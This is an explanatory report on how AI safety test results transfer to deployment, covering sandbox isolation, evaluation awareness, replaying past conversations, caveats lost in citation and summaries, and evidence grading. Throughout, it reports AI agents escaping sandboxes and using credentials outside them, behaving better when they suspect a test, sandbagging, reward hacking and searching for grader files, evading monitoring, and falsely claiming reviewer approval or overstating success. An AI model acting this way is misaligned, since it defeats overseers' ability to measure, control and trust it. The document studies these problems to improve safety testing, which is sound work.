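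AISI's runs give a rough way to separate the two causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went beyond its limits. The faulty prompt may have made this behaviour more likely, but it can't fully explain it.

A better-controlled experiment would run the same model on the same task in a verified sandbox with an imitation internet, and change only the prompt's description of that environment.

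None of these results shows how often released products would misbehave. OpenAI reports that attempts to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. The company made this measurement itself, after the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results. The problem therefore extends beyond a few tests, but the number of cases doesn't show how often it occurs.

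### Testing the boundary itself

A long series of uneventful tests is weak evidence that a test environment is isolated, so somebody has to test the isolation separately. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident, and that those incidents usually came after hundreds of steps. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation even though they could reach the internet.

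A simple attempt to connect from inside would have exposed the open path at Irregular, but not the flaw at OpenAI, where direct access was blocked as intended. Finding an unknown flaw takes a skilled attacker trying to get out, and if that attacker fails, a better one may still succeed. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for such flaws. But a new model may be more skilled than the one that tested the sandbox, and developers run the cyber test because they don't yet know how skilled the new model is.

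OpenAI's technical report recommends several controls that don't depend on each other. If each of two barriers fails in one test out of 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one test out of 10,000. But if both barriers run on the same server, an agent that takes over the server may defeat both, so the second adds almost no protection.

The checks also need repeating. The draft of the new railway standard requires a new review when someone connects a closed network to another network. An AI developer also needs a review before running a more capable model on a network, even if the network hasn't changed.

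## Tests that AI models recognise as tests

A test of an AI model can mislead even if it is realistic and properly isolated, because the model may recognise it as a test and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. The term means that something in the model's output or internal states distinguishes a test from real use, and doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

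Ordinary distribution shift doesn't depend on the system recognising a test. The hospital robot's position sensor doesn't become more accurate when an engineer checks it, and if metal racks interfere with it, the engineer can put racks in the test. Someone testing a language model could copy the deployment setting almost perfectly and still get a misleading result, because the model may recognise the test from one leftover clue. Reweighting the results, as engineers can do with recorded pedestrians, wouldn't help if the model recognises every test, because the data then include no case in which it took the situation to be real.

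The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns, in its discussion of the evaluation gap, that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. But a gap can exist even when the model doesn't recognise the test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a cybersecurity test so realistic that the model takes it for real work, followed by deployment in a setting the test didn't resemble. In that case, removing every clue that it was a test would not have made it a better guide to how the model behaves in deployment.

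### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Researchers can check whether a model can tell tests from real use by asking it to classify transcripts of both, or by looking for a difference in its internal states. Neither method shows that the model makes this distinction without being asked while it is working on a task.

Models sometimes remark unprompted in their written reasoning that they are probably in a test. Researchers count these remarks, but the count gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks from most of the open-weight models it examined, and warns that anyone who monitors only output will miss a model that acts on its awareness silently. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos has already acted on such awareness without any sign of it in its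 reasoning.

The most important question for safety, and the hardest to answer, is whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test. To find out, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested, keep the task the same and measure the effect. Comparing runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't isn't enough, because a strange scenario may cause both the remark and the odd behaviour.

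### Sorting transcripts

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites early work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests from their transcripts and often identify each test's exact purpose.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows a model a transcript, asks whether it came from a test or from deployment, and repeats this with many transcripts and questions. It has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from deployment. Each is either a chat or a session with an agent, and chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the deployment ones. A model that labelled every chat as a test and every agent session as deployment would be right 62% of the time without recognising any signs of testing. Scoring chats and agent sessions separately would remove this advantage.

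*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked at models' internal states instead. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, and checked it on 100 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and 100 items from MASK, an honesty test. The probe could already separate the two in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. It did much better after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies. Models also remarked on being tested more often after that stage. The two sets of text differ in style and subject as well as in purpose, so the probe may partly have detected the style and subject of an honesty test.

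### Rising rates

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) said that models' awareness of being tested had only started to interfere with testing that year. He works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. His team first saw a model remark spontaneously that it was being tested with Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. The rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run from Apollo's work with OpenAI, which used reinforcement learning to reward the model for successful results. Models also searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

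The two published summaries of the talk differ on the starting point. One gives the rise as 2% to 20.6%, while the other takes its low figure from Sonnet 3.7, a different company's model. If the second is right, the numbers compare two models and provide little evidence about the effect of training.

Later models show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

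In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports the model's test results. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states looks for signs that it recognised it was being tested, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs are connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

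cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair, because a model that becomes more honest when it suspects a test and one that becomes more reckless could get the same score.

In the same release, Anthropic also reported testing its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 might be safer, or it might be better at recognising a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world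 behaviour harder to predict.

Awareness probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score in the audit, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from different tests.

### Experiments that change awareness

Hobbhahn reports that models took harmful covert actions more often when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers added it. Testers worry most about this pattern because the models behave better when they think they are in a test.

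Anthropic's experiment on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave a more mixed result. The researchers weakened internal signals associated with being tested or monitored. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without this change. Weakening a signal inside a model may also affect more than awareness, so a model that simply didn't suspect a test might not show the same increase in cooperation.

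OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. They compared six models' results in a test with their results at similar moments in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

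The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, depending on the model. Models therefore also suspect a test in some cases where real users are relying on them, so a model that behaves oddly in tests may sometimes behave oddly in real use too.

A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting planted instructions, it succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because it took the genuine warning for a trick.

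A confusing task might cause both the wrong guess and the failure, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it. The match between test cases and real cases was approximate, and all six models came from one company, but *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar result for another developer's model. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

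A small experiment on Fable 5.2 gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

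Across all of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. Its lower cheating rate may therefore reflect how it behaves in honeypots more than how honest it is in general.

### What a clean record is worth

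A calculation with invented numbers shows how awareness weakens good results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of real situations of a certain kind but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it never recognises tests, the chance that it passes 20 in a row is

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

or about 1 in 1,250, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such a model. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in only 3% of them, and the chance becomes

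0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The clean record now hardly distinguishes this model from a safe one. 200 tests would probably expose it, since its chance of passing all of them is about 0.2%. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would expose it.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. The article also covers "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. If a model might be sandbagging, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

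The calculation assumes that awareness always improves behaviour, but it may not change behaviour at all. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this, its awareness wouldn't affect the result. Fable 5.1 nearly did in peralice's experiment, though it cheated in more than half of the runs either way.

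Some models also misbehave when they know they are in a test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so tests can still reveal problems in such models. OpenAI's study shows that a model that misreads the purpose of a test can also look more dangerous than it is. Developers therefore can't correct for awareness by lowering every good score by a fixed amount. They have to measure the effect of awareness on each model and type of test.

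### Tests built from real use

Tests built from real work should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. According to Business Standard, Anthropic bases some scenarios on transcripts of its staff using its models, then adds realistic computer systems.

OpenAI gave a few staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It says the model then did unwanted things that existing tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, but it was changing the safeguards at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

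Tests made from past failures can't cover a failure nobody has seen. If developers train a model on these tests, the model may learn what they look like. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists possible remedies, including limiting what models learn about evaluations during training and making test environments more like deployment.

Testers may misjudge which details make a test convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Infobae's account of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds that even a real conversation can look artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. Newer models may also recognise a test environment that earlier models took for real, so developers have to keep rebuilding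 their tests.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations and changed only the model. Their method, which they developed at OpenAI, works as follows:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
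2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model, the grader, counts the known kinds. The resulting rates are predictions for the new model.
5. After release, the same grader counts them again in the new model's real conversations.

The new model suspected a test about as often in the replay as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

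For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was almost as good as the replay, which gave the better estimate in only 11 of 20 categories. The replay was better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect replay environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

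This is a serious difficulty for agents, because the files and websites that an agent used in the original session may have changed. Researchers therefore have to imitate the tools, and a poor imitation can distort the result or let the model recognise that it is being tested. The replay also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that develop as a user reacts to the new model.

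Privacy limits what the researchers can replay. The main experiments used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, Codex and access through other companies' software. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. Misbehaviour that occurs mainly in the excluded conversations may not show up.

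Outside researchers can't see the private logs, but they can replay public conversations. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five of its models. Williams and colleagues judge the predictions weaker but still informative. People chose to share those chats, some of them years ago, so the chats may contain few sensitive requests and little of what people now do with AI.

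Even a very good replay can miss rare events. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold for new misbehaviour at about 3 cases per 100,000. If something harmful happens once in a million replies, a replay of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance would require about three million replies. A service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about 100 cases daily. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, because testers can create the dangerous situation on purpose.

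### Comparing predictions with real use

The fifth step of the replay method checks directly whether a test result carried over to deployment. Developers can do the same with any test that predicts a rate. Williams and colleagues ask whether a type of misbehaviour appeared that they hadn't been counting, whether the known types became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

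Agreement between the two rates doesn't prove that either is correct, because the same grader produced both. If the grader misses four out of five deceptive replies, both rates will be a fifth of the true rate and still match. An independent measurement can help expose such an error. Zhang (2026), *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in about another 2%. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so the rates may not hold for coding agents in general.

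The comparison also comes too late to protect the model's first users. A developer can reduce the harm by starting with a small, monitored group, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but a small group produces few conversations, which makes rare failures even harder to find.

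## How caveats are lost when results are retold or reused

Most people who rely on a safety result have never read the original report. They buy a component that has already passed its tests, or they hear of the result through a citation, a summary or a news story. Whoever retells the result has to shorten it, and the conditions under which it holds are easy to cut because the claim still makes sense without them.

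### Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One line of that software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which has a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 4's path, the number stayed below that limit while the program ran. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit.

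When the conversion failed, each unit shut down, as its specification required for any such error. That rule made sense for a random hardware fault, because a backup can take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second before the active unit. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

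The engineers could have protected the conversion. They had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but they protected only four because they had to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The condition was true on Ariane 4, but even there nobody had fully worked out what values the number could take after lift-off.

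Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the source code contained no explanation of that decision. The board concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though no one had intended this. The unit's specification, where a new project would look first, listed no restrictions on use.

The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no new figure to compare with the old limit and was not told to test for the new trajectory. A ground test with simulated signals for that trajectory would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

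The program that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5. On earlier rockets it kept running briefly after lift-off so that controllers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. The board presumes that the project kept the program because changing software that worked seemed unwise. Leaving working software alone is usually sensible, but the evidence that this program worked came from Ariane 4 flights.

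### Claims that harden through citation

Scientific papers can lose a condition in a similar way. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist, showed this in 2009 by mapping how 242 papers cited one another on the claim that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in inclusion body myositis. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes the three mechanisms he identified. Authors neglected papers that weakened the claim (citation bias). Papers with no data of their own spread it further (amplification). Some authors turned a hypothesis into a fact just by citing it (invention).

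Caveats can be lost without anyone lying. Suppose one paper reports that a planner "may reduce collisions in simulated corridors". A second paper cites it for the statement that the planner reduces collisions, and a third cites the second. A reader of the third paper sees a citation for the claim, but not the word "may" or any mention of simulated corridors.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The analysis started from 51 follow-up studies and covered 72 papers in total. One article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations, while authors who believed in it cited each other heavily. However, citation counts don't show why authors didn't cite a paper, and the researchers who did this analysis were themselves sceptical of the evidence for the surgery.

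Inaccurate citations are common enough to matter when a result is retold several times. *MyCites* cites a study in which Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the statement at all, and another 11.1% were open to a different reading, sometimes the opposite one. If each citation in a chain of five had an independent 7.2% chance of being unsupported, about 31% of such chains would contain at least one unsupported citation.

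Some repeated claims cannot be traced to an original source. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* describes an attempt to trace a much-repeated claim about suicide among doctors. The researchers could not identify a single primary source. Every chain of citations ended in a paper that gave no further citation, did not appear to contain the claim, or was inaccessible.

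### Summaries by language models

Many readers now get their summaries from a chatbot. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category instead of the people studied ("children like sweets");
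- put a past result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

One original abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe".

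The table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and the reason is unknown. Using the models' least random setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

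Peters and Chin-Yee measured wording and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. A change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" is often harmless. They tested the newer models in March 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 600 model summaries of full articles with summaries by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. In the abstract, they write that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85). If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, that ratio would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, or 1.7 times the experts' share. The figure also combines models whose odds ratios ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee add that expert writers may exaggerate less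 than a university press office would.

News reports of the study dropped more caveats. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* presents "five times" as a result for ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, based on 4,900 summaries. The figure comes from the comparison with human writers, which used only 600 of those summaries and none from Llama. Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases". That number is Llama's 93% minus the 20% already present in the abstracts, and it counts broad conclusions, not false ones. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, which carries the news release, did keep the words "some chatbots".

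Later evidence on how carefully models word their claims is mixed. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on 936 studies that AI agents carried out and wrote up. The agents often overstated null findings when reviewers saw only the text. Yet in a blind comparison, their papers scored higher than recent human preprints on how well the claims matched the evidence. The agents were describing their own experiments, so the result does not replicate the summary study.

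### One trial, two headlines

A trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory biology shows how one result can be reduced to two opposite claims. The trial was prompted by the worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Participants tried to make a harmless virus in an equipped laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance.

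The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The trial's organiser, a non-profit, gives the rates for single tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
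| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The counts behind the last row are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

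Shortening this result to "Models do not help novices" turns "no significant difference" into "no difference". The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, so the data are compatible with models greatly hindering or greatly helping novices. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The short version also omits partial progress. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

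The claim "Models help novices by 40%" leaves out different caveats. Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the trial, and its interval includes the possibility that models made no difference or even hindered novices. The estimate is also for one hypothetical task, not for making a virus from start to finish. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that ratio would give 8.7%, or about two more people in every hundred.

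Both versions leave out the date of the models and don't mention that their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off. Turning them off is appropriate for a study of what a model could teach someone who got past the classifiers, but a member of the public using the ordinary product might have received less help.

Even careful summaries omit caveats. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says that the models "provided no significant uplift" and gives the counts of four and five. It also mentions that better models had appeared since and that a follow-up trial was due later in 2026. It leaves out the interval, the later estimate and the fact that filters were disabled. The headline of Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* is correct but uninformative without the other group's 55%. Active Site's own summary gives a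 range of 0.69 to 2.4, which matches the estimate for the three core tasks. A writer who put that range next to "1.4 times" would be mixing two different quantities.

A later analysis changed the interpretation of the cloning result. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. According to the original coding, 56 people in the group with LLMs had requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, rechecked the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts and found that many participants had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21%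 (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable, so 41% is probably too high for the rest. Still, anyone who quotes the null result without "mid-2025" is relying partly on errors that newer models may not make.

### Who is surest of a result

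METR (2026) published the reflections of one of the trial's senior authors, whose conclusions are more cautious than either headline. He writes that the trial covers only one threat, a novice in a laboratory, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. They could understate the effects if participants are slow to learn how to use the models. In this trial, 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them work out what had gone wrong.

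The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this kind of difference in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The people who built and tested the guidance systems knew their weaknesses and had doubts. So did outsiders hostile to the missile programmes. The people in between, who were committed to the technology but had not produced the evidence for it, were the most confident. MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty with a dip in the middle, which he called the certainty trough.

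The curve is a sketch based on one field, not a measurement. After studying climate modellers, Myanna Lahsen argued in 2005 that the people who build a model can be overconfident about it too, and that they are often also its users. Ariane 5 also fits the curve poorly, because the engineers who judged the three variables safe worked as closely with the software as anyone and were wrong about one of them.

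The trial's effect on other people's confidence is harder to determine. METR reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of biological risk estimates narrowed notably after forecasters saw the result. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, which could have the same effect, and closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them became more confident.

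### Reporting conditions in a standard form

One remedy is to require authors to report conditions in a fixed format. Medicine has CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, and Hong and colleagues say their study satisfies the 2025 version. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues found that trials in journals endorsing CONSORT reported most of the items more completely, although many reports still had gaps. Those journals may already have been stricter before they endorsed it. The review also assessed the original papers, not later accounts of them, and a complete paper can still lead to a misleading headline.

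AI developers have a similar document, the model card, which describes a model's training, uses and limits. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in 2024 and found that authors filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The team also added detailed cards to 42 popular models, and downloads rose moderately. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that anyone who downloaded a model kept within its stated limits.

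*Micropublications* proposes a machine-readable format that links each claim to the statements, data and methods supporting it, so that a reader could follow a citation back to the original experiment. This would help with invented claims and broken citation chains, but it can't supply a condition that the authors never wrote down. The survey of 104 papers on robots and similar machines suggests that such omissions are common.

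Whether a condition survives retelling probably also depends on where it appears. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their paper's title and the interval in the abstract. They mention only in the body that the classifiers were disabled, and Active Site's summary mentions this in a footnote. The Ariane 5 inquiry took a similar view of software. It called for every restriction on use to be made explicit to reviewers, and for the documents that justify a design to get the same attention as the code.

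An experiment could test whether putting the conditions inside the main claim works. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same safety result, with the conditions in the main claim for one group and in a separate section for the other, then ask whether the result applies to a new site where one condition is false. The difference in the share of wrong answers between the groups would measure the benefit more directly than counting completed checklist items.

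## Checking whether a result holds in a new setting

Even when a safety result lists all its conditions, engineers still have to check whether those conditions hold where they plan to use it. They can write down exactly what they want to claim, adjust the old results for known differences, test in both settings, and monitor the conditions during use. Each step usually takes more work than the one before, and an early step may show that the claim is too ambitious.

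### Stating the claim and grading its evidence

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a format for the first step. It uses "sandbox" to mean any controlled test environment, including a simulator or a supervised trial with real equipment. A full description of a sandbox covers eight things: the system under test, the model of its surroundings, the boundary that contains the test, the inputs that testers can vary, the measurements, the ways to intervene, the records, and the risks that remain.

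The testers then make two separate statements. The first is that the system had a certain property in the scenarios they ran, in the test environment and under the test's assumptions. The second is the conclusion they want to draw about deployment, which the test supports only as far as the assumptions justify.

One worked example is a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm does well in a large simulated test, and researchers have compared its simulated results with real ones on ordinary tasks. Its maker wants to conclude that the arm can work safely beside people. Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions behind such a conclusion into six kinds. The illustrations in the table are simplified.

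| Kind of assumption | What it would mean for the robot arm |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The simulated gripper presses as hard as the real one |
| Coverage | The scenarios include the dangerous events, such as a hand in the way |
| Observability | The records would show a brief spike in force |
| Containment | The test itself can't hurt anyone |
| Transfer | What happened in the test is a guide to the factory floor |
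| Governance | Someone with the right authority reviews the records before a decision |

Next, the testers grade the evidence. Singh and colleagues distinguish fifteen types, from the realism of the sensors to the quality of the approval records, and grade each as strong, moderate, weak or absent. If nobody can tell, it counts as absent. The claim then gets the lowest grade among the types it needs:

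L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of evidence types whose failure would invalidate it, and e(d) is the grade of each.

Three types of evidence for the robot arm are strong, because the simulator records everything, lets testers vary the scenes and can run huge numbers of them. The comparison with real tasks is moderate. The other types are weak, because nobody has validated the contact forces or the delay between seeing and moving, or tested what happens if an object in view triggers hidden behaviour planted in the model. The claim that the arm is safe beside people is therefore weak too. A million more simulated runs wouldn't change this, and measuring the real gripper's force wouldn't be enough while the delay and the hidden behaviour remain untested.

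The maker can still make a narrower claim, such as that one version of the software does better than another on the ordinary tasks used to compare them.

The rule sets an upper limit. Singh and colleagues note that it gives no probability of safety, and that strong grades throughout wouldn't prove that the evidence is sufficient. The grade also depends on who draws up Rel(D). A maker who leaves timing off the list gets a better grade, so Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice, based on the hazards and the relevant standards. The grades in their examples are their own judgements about hypothetical tests. The method is most useful for deciding what to measure next.

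The same rule applies to AI agents. If an agent scores well with simulated tools but no one has shown that the permission controls would contain it, the claim that it is safe to use with real accounts is graded "absent".

### Reweighting results by type of task

Sometimes the two settings differ mainly in how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose a company tests an office agent and finds that it takes an unsafe action in 0.5% of simple tasks, where one person gives all the instructions, and in 8% of tasks that involve several parties. In the test, 80% of tasks are simple, so the overall rate is

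0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%

In the customer's office, only 40% of tasks are simple, and the rate becomes

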